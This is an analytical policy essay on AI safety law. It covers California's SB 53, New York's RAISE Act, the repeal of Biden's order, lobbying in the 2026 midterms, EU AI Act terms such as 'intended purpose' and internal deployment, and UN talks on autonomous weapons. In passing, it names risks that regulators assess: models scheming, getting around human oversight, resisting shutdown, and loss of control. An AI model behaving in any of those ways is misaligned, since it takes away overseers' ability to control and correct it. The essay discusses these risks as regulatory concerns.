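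The scope of these laws comes little from earlier accountability rules. Laws on biased automated decisions, such as Colorado's 2024 law, classify systems by the decisions they help make, for example about jobs or loans. California's SB 53 classifies them by the computation used in training and covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The laws' tools are more familiar, since ethics and accountability groups had been asking for published documentation, outside audits and whistleblower protection for years.

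The states borrowed more from recent rules on general-purpose AI. SB 53 repeats the threshold of "10^26 integer or floating-point operations" from Biden's order, which President Trump had revoked eight months before Newsom signed the law. Its definition of a foundation model closely follows one that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 and the EU later dropped. Both borrowings fit Moës's prediction that officials would copy earlier wording.

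Parts of SB 1047 also came back. New York restored the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois restored the yearly audit less than two years after the veto. None of the three laws includes the shutdown requirement or the duty of care.

### The repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was the 59th item in a list of revocations, at section 2(ggg) of another order, according to the US Code note that CustomsMobile reproduces. Three days later, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump told his advisers to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order.

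The change of government was plainly the main reason Biden's AI order was revoked. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, complaining that it imposed left-wing ideas as well as holding back innovation. That suggests the civil-rights provisions made the safety provisions easier to repeal. A narrower order on weapons, hacking and loss of control might have lasted longer, although Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's orders that had nothing to do with AI.

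Some safety advocates blamed their own side. One contributor to the discussion of *Shift resources to advocacy now* called it careless to push for an order that only one party supported, and wanted Republicans to endorse such proposals publicly first. According to the same discussion, advocates pushed for it anyway because many of them believed that time was running out and, correctly, that Congress would do nothing significant soon.

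Leicht, writing a few weeks before the repeal, thought advocates should have concentrated on building institutions, which attract less opposition than binding rules. The record partly supports this. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute it had set up in the weeks around Biden's order, but in June 2025 it removed "safety" from the name and gave the institute a new emphasis on innovation and national security.

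### Washington in 2025 and 2026

With no federal AI law in place, industry's main goal became stopping states from passing their own. Some members of Congress tried twice in 2025 to override state AI laws and failed both times. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state laws from a budget bill. Safety advocates shared this victory with a much larger alliance of opponents, including state officials from both parties and campaigners for children's safety. In December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

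Congress refused to override state AI laws, even though an override was the industry's top priority and the industry lobbied heavily. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Rojas (2026) reports in *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI that year.

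In June 2026 the federal government moved towards controlling frontier models on national security grounds. Trump signed an order that called for a voluntary arrangement under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it was not intended to require licences. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare concluded in October that the result was a licensing system in practice.

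Safety advocates had wanted officials to be able to hold back a dangerous model, and now officials had done so. But no safety law specified when officials should act, what evidence they needed or how a company could appeal. People outside government can't easily judge whether the power makes anyone safer, because in November the administration was still refusing to release information about the arrangement. As with the 2022 chip controls, the government took stronger action on national security grounds than any campaign for regulation had achieved, but safety advocates had little say over its purpose.

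Congress also returned to the subject. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI developers sincerely think AI might kill everyone this decade. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were drafting a safety bill with the majority leader, John Thune. Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a rival bill to ban superintelligence. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the policy window was "open, for now".

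*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) described a plan to make companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions. This duty of care resembled the one Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The draft would also have let Washington block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

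Safety advocates faced an awkward trade-off, because the federal bill was stronger than the state laws in some respects but would have replaced them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, organised a letter in reply. In it, ARI (2026) and its allies asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included FLI and CAIS's political arm, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. Safety advocates had no comparable alliance in 2023.

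The talks stalled anyway. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about how far to go. By the end of the month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) cast doubt on whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. Lobbying may have contributed, but disagreement among senators about a bill's scope can be enough to stall it.

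### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The donors it lists include OpenAI's leaders and Anthropic, which had different aims. The largest network, Leading the Future, opposed strict regulation and got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. A rival network, Public First, supported regulation.

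The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. He lost in June. Other legislators could easily have taken this as a warning, though Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI.

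After that, the money was less effective. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the networks were changing tactics amid a backlash from both parties, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that cryptocurrency and AI groups had together spent $250 million, and that most of what they put into competitive races went to losing candidates. Republicans did badly in general that year, so these defeats don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, but they do show that spending alone could not get the industry the Congress it wanted.

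### Would draft bills have made a difference?

Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist sympathetic to the safety community, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2023 that the community had neglected Washington. He had friends who thought AI might kill everyone but had never heard of Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint, or of Ted Lieu. Because they were not building relationships with policymakers, he said, policymakers relied on the people building AI. He thought they stayed away partly for social reasons, because San Francisco was more exciting and worrying about AI in Washington felt like exile.

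Klein proposed having "ideas on the shelf" before a crisis, from people lawmakers already knew and trusted. A small organisation could do this. Klein recalled a cryptocurrency group in Washington with perhaps six or twelve staff. It became important when Congress suddenly had a fight over cryptocurrency, because its staff were there to answer the phone.

Akash complained that many congressional staff asked for draft legislation when Akash had only ideas for a licensing system, which grew into a paper of more than 20 pages. In the comments on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, one reader wrote that until recently people in AI governance had "very few policy asks for government". The same reader knew of someone who had left a promising career in government because the community had given them nothing to ask for. This lack of requests resulted directly from the decision to put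 off concrete proposals until the research was done.

But some proposals had already been written. In April 2023, before Akash's first meeting, Alstott wrote a detailed licensing proposal and, by his own account, shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Nothing came of it in Congress. Ethics and accountability groups had a finished bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and The Hill noted that Congress had yet to consider it. Klein and Akash warned that Congress rarely passes anything. Klein found lawmakers more afraid of slowing innovation than of letting it move too fast, and a well-drafted bill would not have changed that.

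The Senate talks of 2026 are even stronger evidence that a lack of draft legislation was not the main obstacle. Senators had a text, the majority leader's involvement, a frightened public and an AI company calling for action, but they still could not agree. A safety bill in 2023 would have had fewer of these advantages.

Drafts seem to have been more useful outside Congress. Biden could turn advice into an executive order within months, and one party controlled both the legislature and the governor's office in each of the three states that passed frontier AI laws. SB 1047 failed, but legislators elsewhere reused parts of it. A draft as complete as SB 1047, written in 2021 or 2022, might have given governors and presidents something to work from when ChatGPT appeared, even if Congress had ignored it.

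Leicht argues nearly the opposite, that advocates pushed binding rules too early and taught their opponents to organise. This is partly right, since the people who fought SB 1047 now know one another and have their arguments ready. But the number of AI lobbying contracts had already more than doubled in 2023, before Wiener introduced the bill. Companies with this much money at stake would probably have organised against the first serious rule whenever it came.

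## Which inherited terms hindered safety advocates, and which helped them?

The terms that have most hindered safety advocates in Europe came from EU product law, not from ethics scholars or industry lobbyists. The Commission took them from rules for things like machinery and medical devices, and they are a poor fit for a dangerous model that its maker never sells. Other inherited ideas have helped, such as documentation, incident reports and outside audits. Accountability groups and older regulators wanted these well before anyone regulated frontier models, and safety rules now rely on them.

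### Two phrases from product law

Under EU product law, a manufacturer generally has to show that a product is safe for its intended purpose before placing it on the market. The AI Act kept the phrases "intended purpose" and "placing on the market", as Pistillo (2025) explains in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*.

A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. That works for a pacemaker, which does one thing, but much less well for a chatbot that can write a sonnet, a tax return or a computer virus, because the provider's description covers only a fraction of what people can do with it.

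"Placing on the market" means making something available on the EU market for the first time. A company makes a model available by supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. A 2008 EU regulation on product checks already defined availability in terms of supply, ten years before the EU had an AI strategy.

The phrases also suited the EU's legal powers. The EU can pass laws only where its treaties allow, and a few more safety researchers in the 2018 expert group could not have changed those treaties. Gstrein and colleagues note that the Act rests mainly on the power to harmonise single-market rules, together with a power over privacy. Officials who rely on a power over markets will tend to write about things that companies put on the market.

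Ethics and civil-liberties groups also disliked this inheritance. Gstrein and colleagues describe how civil-society organisations and academics asked for more attention to fundamental rights, and how Parliament tried to move the law in that direction during 2023. The resulting law includes some bans that protect rights, but most of its provisions are still about product safety. So it is misleading to say that safety researchers left the EU law's basic terms to ethics scholars, who were struggling with the same terms.

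A company can also use "intended purpose" to avoid duties. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were already trying to reduce their regulatory exposure by ruling out high-risk uses in their customer terms. The 2022 French and Czech drafts had offered makers much the same way to avoid duties.

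### A dangerous model that never leaves the company

Suppose a Californian lab with an office in Dublin trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which is 30 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and three times California's threshold for frontier models. Tests show that the model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations. The lab decides not to release it, but engineers in both offices use a version with few safeguards to write code and run experiments for the lab's next model.

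Much of this already happens. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites a May 2026 estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes companies using "helpful-only" models, designed to comply with any request, for their own research. An internal system may also have access to private code and permission to start training runs, which no customer would get.

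The table shows how the main rules would probably apply to the lab.

| Rules | Do they apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules during training and testing | Mostly no | The Act exempts research and development before a system goes into service |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Almost certainly no | Writing code for AI research is not one of the listed purposes |
| EU duty to notify the Commission about a very large model | Unclear | The duty falls on "providers", and a lab that sells nothing may not be one |
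| EU duties on systemic risk | Disputed | They begin when a company places the model on the market |
| California's rules on internal use | Yes, if the lab's revenue exceeds $500 million | The law mentions internal use explicitly |

The model's ability to help somebody black out a city makes no difference under the law's rules on high-risk systems, because the lab doesn't intend that use.

On systemic risk, the lab's lawyers would first argue that, in the ordinary meaning of the words, a company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on any market. They could add that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. They could also cite Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which exempts a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for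 others and do not affect people's rights.

Pistillo sets out an argument for the opposite conclusion, which has three steps:

1. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, and this includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
2. A model needs tools, permissions and computing power to do useful work in a lab. Once it has them, it is part of an AI system.
3. Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

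If all three steps hold, the lab has to evaluate its model and reduce the risks even if no customer ever sees it. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, also interpret "putting into service" as referring to internal deployment. Charlotte Stix once coordinated the EU's expert group on AI, so at least one person who was in Brussels early is now working on the problems that the Act's wording left behind.

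The third step is the most vulnerable, because Recital 97 supports both sides. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. The lab could reply that the internal model is not essential because its engineers could write the next model's code by hand. That reply gets weaker as the model does more of the work. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

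The lab might also claim the Act's exemption for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because it covers only systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and the preamble distinguishes such research from work on products. Pistillo draws an analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By that analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to be deceptive so that they can study deception safely, but not a system that improves the company's next product. Pistillo concedes that the analogy has limits, since purely scientific projects can be very large, as the Large Hadron Collider is.

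If the lab took the system away from its Dublin staff, the EU could claim authority only when someone used the system's output in Europe. It probably couldn't regulate work that stayed in California.

Even if the Commission won on all these points, it might not learn much. Kwon and Casper argue that if a company keeps a model internal, European regulators would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. The detailed report on a model's abilities is due when the company places the model on the market. Officials could therefore learn about an accident without having known what the model could do.

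### How hard were these terms to change?

Lawmakers have repeatedly worked around the two product-law phrases without removing them. France reinterpreted "intended purpose" in 2022, and in 2023 negotiators wrote separate rules for general-purpose models, based on what a model can do. But those rules still begin to apply when a company places a model on the market.

The European Union's 2026 revision, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), could have changed both phrases but instead gave intended purpose more weight. A system can be classed as high-risk if it performs a safety function in a product, and under the revision, whether it performs one depends on what the provider intends the system to do.

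The same regulation contains the best evidence that the phrase is not fixed. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems whose providers intend them for this, as well as systems where such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. An image generator for fashion designers would be illegal if anyone could easily use it to undress people in photographs and its maker had done little to prevent this.

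Safety advocates could ask for the same wording about help with biological weapons. A provider would then have to prevent a foreseeable outcome regardless of its instructions. However, lawmakers wrote the ban after "nudification" apps had spread widely, and they may be less willing to depart from a familiar phrase for a harm that nobody has yet suffered.

American states, which did not have to fit their laws into European product law, dealt with internal use much more directly. Kwon and Casper show that California and New York both require the largest developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. These developers must also send officials confidential summaries of the assessments every quarter.

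Yet both states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a report on a model only when it releases the model. They also require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, but they don't define the word. A company could run a powerful model for months and claim that its use was not yet extensive.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill U.S. senators introduced in September 2025, has an even larger gap. It would have officials evaluate models for scheming and loss of control, two of the safety community's main fears, but its ban on deploying noncompliant models applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that officials therefore have no way to enforce the ban against a model the developer keeps in its custody.

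The bill's drafters were worried about the right danger but still chose to regulate at release, so it is harder to blame the gap in Europe only on the people who got to Brussels first. Release is an easy moment to regulate because everyone can see it, whereas a company can move a model from experiments to daily work without any single event for an official to identify.

Some older kinds of safety regulation start earlier than product law. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must send regulators their trial plans before they test anything. Either would have been a better starting point than product law for rules on frontier models. But the Commission's 2021 draft mostly covered systems such as exam-marking software, for which permanent inspectors would have been excessive.

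### How "systemic risk" let catastrophe into the Act

"Systemic risk" entered the AI Act during the negotiations and has been much more useful to safety advocates than the product-law terms. Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission's FAQ explains that such a model could have a significant effect on the EU market through its reach, or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Even catastrophic harms are still defined by their effect on the market, though this presumably covers human extinction.

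The preamble is more specific about what could go wrong. *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website for the Act, includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The Commission's expert group had reduced its passage on long-term risk to a footnote in 2019, but in 2024 the EU put several of the same worries into the preamble of a binding law.

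The recital is part of the law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. It never mentions extinction, and the largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". It also attributes the passage on control to "international approaches", so the negotiators seem to have taken these concerns from discussions abroad rather than from anything safety researchers had put into earlier European texts.

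Recital 110 also covers ethics scholars' concerns, listing bias, discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy alongside self-replicating models. This breadth probably made the term easier to accept, because people with very different fears could support it.

Duties on systemic risk still depend partly on release. Under *Recital 114*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, companies should evaluate a model with systemic risk "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". That could be too late for a model like the one in the Californian lab, because the engineers would have been relying on it for months.

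A less prominent definition has also helped. The Act's definition of "risk", in the European Commission's *Article 3*, counts both the probability and the severity of a harm, as the Centre for the Governance of AI had asked in June 2020. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. It would cause an average of 100 deaths a year, as many as a fault that certainly kills 100 people every year. A test of likelihood alone, like the White Paper's, would identify only the fault. Safety advocates inherited this definition, which was already common in EU law, and it suited them very well.

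### Which risks should officials put first?

Recital 110 does not rank the risks it lists, so the European Commission's AI Office decides how to rank them. The Commission describes systemic risks as including risks to fundamental rights and safety, and loss of control over a model. The office has limited staff, so it may not be able to investigate them all.

The dispute over priorities began before the law was finished. A commentary from a Brussels think tank, CEPS's *EU policymakers* (2023), congratulated EU lawmakers for ignoring "the sirens of 'effective altruism' and 'long-termism'" and for putting fundamental rights first. It regretted that governments elsewhere were turning to softer measures and giving almost all their attention to safety. When enforcement of core parts of the Act was approaching, a regulatory news service asked the question outright in MLex's *Is effective altruism's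 catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*

Each side has a reasonable case. Officials can already identify people harmed by a biased system and measure whether a fix works. Loss of control is harder to measure, but a regulator that waits for a clear example may be too late to respond. National authorities also deal with many harms to rights, while only the AI Office has the power to supervise frontier models in the EU. The office therefore has good reason to spend a large share of its time on catastrophic risks, even if they are not the most important risks overall.

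The 2026 revision made the choice harder. With some exceptions, it put the AI Office in sole charge of AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If a frontier developer sells its own tool for sorting job applications, the same office may have to check the tool for discrimination and the model for dangerous abilities. EU lawmakers evidently saw the problem, because they asked the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

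### Tools that both sides can use

Safety rules borrow many of their methods, such as audits and incident reports, from accountability groups and older regulation. Many industries use these methods, so a resemblance between two laws does not always prove that one copied the other. But nobody had to invent them for frontier AI, and officials already knew how they worked.

Documentation has the clearest history. In 2021 the Commission proposed that providers of high-risk systems write technical documentation. In 2022 France proposed extending this duty to makers of general-purpose systems, and the final law applies it to makers of general-purpose models. The Commission's FAQ says the documentation must cover a model's architecture, its training and testing data, the computing power used to develop it and its energy consumption. The same documentation is therefore useful to officials worried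 about bias, who can look at the data, and to those worried about dangerous abilities, who can look at the computing power.

In 2022, the non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called for independent evaluation. Four years later, Illinois required yearly outside audits of large frontier developers. The Illinois audits serve a different purpose from the Blueprint's, but both rest on the idea that a company should not be the only judge of its own system.

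The EU has been less consistent about audits. Its 2022 Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks and to undergo yearly audits. The AI Act also requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks, but it doesn't require a comparable audit. A social network can therefore face stricter outside checks than the developer of a model that could help with a cyberattack.

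The Commission's 2021 draft already required incident reporting for high-risk systems, and the final law extends it to models with systemic risk. California and New York shorten their usual reporting deadlines to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials learn from such reports what has gone wrong but, as Kwon and Casper point out, very little about the months of normal operation beforehand.

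Whistleblower protection can fill part of that gap. Accountability groups had wanted it for years, and California's SB 53 gives it to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also set up an anonymous channel for these employees' concerns and give monthly updates on any investigation. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law.

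California's version is narrower than ethics researchers might have hoped. It probably would not cover a contractor who labels training data and notices that it is full of racist material. For the lab in the example, though, these protections could matter more than anything else in the law, because if the lab never releases a model, a worried employee may be the only person who can tell an official what it does.

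### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

The two sides shared these tools while arguing bitterly about priorities. From 2023, many critics said that warnings about extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a series of articles on this theme, including "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

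The argument is that legislators, journalists and donors have limited time, and a disaster that might kill everyone will always sound more important than a benefits office that wrongly cuts off a few thousand real families, even if the disaster is speculative. Suresh Venkatasubramanian expressed a version of this when he worried that Congress would give AI only "one shot". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another version, by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

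Ethics researchers also argued that talk of extinction serves industry. A company that warns its product may one day threaten humanity is also advertising the product's power. Rules about future systems cost the company less today than rules about discrimination or copyright, and a licensing system might keep out competitors.

The record supports this only in part. OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress to require licences in 2023, a few months after the company had urged the EU to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. But some companies seem to have been happier with the warnings about catastrophe than with the rules that followed. OpenAI and Meta later opposed California's SB 1047, and several companies fought the EU's plans for the most capable models, even though the warnings were supposed to make such rules convenient for them.

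Safety researchers replied that both kinds of harm require much the same oversight. An official who can inspect a company's records, order tests and demand incident reports can check a model for racial bias and for knowledge of biological weapons. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who worry about one danger from AI usually become more willing to worry about others.

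This reply is convincing about legal powers but less so about inspectors' time. An inspector who spends a month testing whether a model resists shutdown can't spend that month on a hiring tool. The same rules also don't always cover both problems, since a law that applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations will miss the smaller systems that decide who gets a flat.

### What the experiments found

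Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, the participants came from the US and the UK, and the researchers compared how different portrayals of AI's risks affected their views.

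In one study, warnings about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants worried more about present harms than distant ones. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present problems.

The result is more credible because Hoes does not seem to have been looking for it. Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. The LessWrong post criticizes the phrase but fairly points out that any bias probably favored the opposite result. The study also had so many participants that it would probably have detected a large effect.

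However, the experiments measured what members of the public worry about, and the critics were at least as concerned about institutions. A Senate committee has limited time for hearings, so it has more trouble attending to two risks at once than a voter does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the findings leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Evidence on that question will probably remain weaker, because researchers can't run randomized experiments on how parliaments respond to hearing about extinction.

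President Biden's order and the EU's final law both covered present harms as well as catastrophic ones, but neither text can show how much stronger the civil-rights provisions might have been if officials had worked on nothing else.

Other research suggests that safety advocates may need to talk about present harms to make their own case. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and see no link to their own lives. Concern about AI rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

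Most of these researchers work for organisations that run campaigns or want AI governed more strictly, so they had a practical interest in finding messages that work. Their conclusion also fits poorly with the success of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 petition to prohibit superintelligence, which had 134,015 signatures when the institute listed it beside its other letters. But signing a petition takes much less effort than lasting mobilisation.

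### Alliances

Some campaigners stopped treating the two causes as rivals quite early. On 25 October 2023, FLI and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future: On Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats*, in which they asked for three specific US policies to address current and future harms together. Seven months earlier, several of the best-known ethics researchers had rejected FLI's call for a pause.

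FLI's pause letter relied on readers accepting a story about where AI was heading, which Margaret Mitchell and others did not accept. The October letter probably benefited from proposing policies instead, because people can support the same policy for different reasons. An organisation worried about biased algorithms and one worried about extinction might both want a regulator that can refuse a licence.

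In February 2024 FLI also joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in an open letter about the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. Luciano Floridi had objected two years earlier that fear of superintelligence distracted people from climate change, and the two groups asked governments to act on both. Their letter gathered 2,672 signatures, far fewer than the petition against superintelligence.

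These partnerships came after the most important early decisions. By the time FLI and Encode Justice published their letter, the EU's draft was two and a half years old and White House officials had almost finished Biden's order. In the expert group of 2018 and 2019, only Thomas Metzinger and perhaps a few others had wanted both "red lines" and a passage on long-term risk.

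## Would earlier entry have produced better rules?

Earlier entry would probably have made the EU's rules slightly better and changed little in American law. In 2018 it was hard to ask for the tools that safety advocates now value most, such as compute thresholds and tests for dangerous abilities, because nobody had built the models those tools apply to. People entered three other debates early, on autonomous weapons, robots and British AI policy, with very uneven results.

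### What could researchers have asked for in 2018?

A compute threshold was possible in principle, and one respondent to the White House had sketched something similar in 2016. But in 2018 nobody could give a good reason for choosing a particular number. The reason came later, from evidence that larger language models are more capable. That evidence was only starting to appear when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019.

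Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked at OpenAI when it developed GPT-2. Five years later, in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) recalls that OpenAI built versions with between 120 million and 1.5 billion parameters and saw their abilities jump with size. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight tasks, although OpenAI had not tuned it for them. These results were an early argument for regulating models by scale, and they came eight months after the European Commission had appointed its expert group.

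Clark's figures also suggest that a threshold from that time would have aged badly. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and doubled it to $100,000 to be safe. By 2024, on an equally cautious estimate, the cost had fallen to $500. It fell partly because computing became cheaper, which would have brought students and hobbyists over a fixed threshold, and partly because algorithms improved, which would have let developers build equally capable models with less computation and stay under it. Officials could have kept adjusting the number, as the Commission can now, but a rule that began by covering GPT-2 would have looked excessive for years.

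Tests for dangerous abilities were even further off. Checking whether a language model could help with biological weapons was pointless when no model could give useful answers about biology. OpenAI warned that people might use GPT-2's successors for misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam, but according to Clark it had not run enough experiments to justify each of these fears, though it had compared synthetic news articles with real ones. A law written in 2018 could have required developers to test for dangerous abilities without specifying which ones or how, which is close to the box-ticking that the forum writer Nicolas feared in 2022.

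Published safety frameworks depended less on new technology. Operators of nuclear plants already wrote safety plans for their regulators, so somebody could have proposed the same for AI labs. But detailed proposals for frontier models came much later. One was a July 2023 white paper by a broad coalition of experts, some of whom cited it in a Lawfare article published after the turmoil on OpenAI's board.

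The work governance researchers had ready in 2018 was much more abstract. Bostrom and colleagues wanted conclusions that people of any political outlook could accept, so they asked how the arrival of superintelligence should shift whatever priorities someone already has. For example, a person might give economic equality a different weight once machines can do almost all work. They compared the result to a vector field, a map of arrows that show direction. An official could learn from their paper to put more effort into AI safety, but not how much more or through what kind of law.

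One of their suggestions might even have done harm. They raised the possibility of favouring development paths that give one actor enough power to stabilise the world in an emergency. A defence ministry could easily have concluded that this actor should be its own country.

Safety researchers could have made better requests, such as asking governments to keep AI developers legally liable for harm. In the 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, Brown explained that if a developer has to pay when its autonomous vehicle hits a school bus, it has a reason to be careful even if no official knows what to test for. Brown advised governments not to give AI blanket protection from liability just to speed up its adoption, advice that applies equally to GPT-2 and GPT-4.

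Brown also pointed out that governments tolerate different amounts of risk. The US builds most of its flood defences to withstand a storm with a 1% chance of happening in a given year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such storm is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Safety researchers could have asked governments in 2018 what yearly risk of an AI disaster they would accept, because answering that doesn't require knowing how future systems work.

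In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI asked governments to measure AI's abilities and effects on society more systematically. This useful request, together with money for safety research, incident reports and a clause on systems with many uses, would have made a respectable list of proposals for 2018. The clause would have mattered most in Brussels, because the Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for such systems.

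### Eleven years of asking for a weapons ban

The safety community entered the debate on autonomous weapons early. In a July 2015 open letter, the Future of Life Institute (2015) called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The letter eventually had 2,981 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 from others. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists the Cambridge centre's co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price among the first signatories, along with its advisers Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell. Two years later the Future of Life Institute (2017) publicised a similar appeal from AI and robotics companies.

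Safety researchers also had allies, because human-rights groups were already campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons, but there is still no treaty. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states. In September 2026 the members agreed on a non-binding text, which The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called a breakthrough. Midway through a conference that November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted about three quarters of the members as supporting binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

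Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that the conference ended with a promise to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether they would be legally binding.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened on the last night. The majority had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the US, they replaced "protocol" with an instrument containing both binding and non-binding parts, and by about two in the morning the draft no longer settled whether any of it would be binding. Russia still reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". FLI's president, Max Tegmark, blamed the convention's consensus principle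 for "an empty agreement".

The consensus rule gives every member a veto, which early campaigning can't remove. The weapons case is therefore too pessimistic a guide to the EU, where governments adopted the AI Act by majority vote. It's a better guide to the prospects of a global treaty on superintelligence, which would achieve little without both the US and China.

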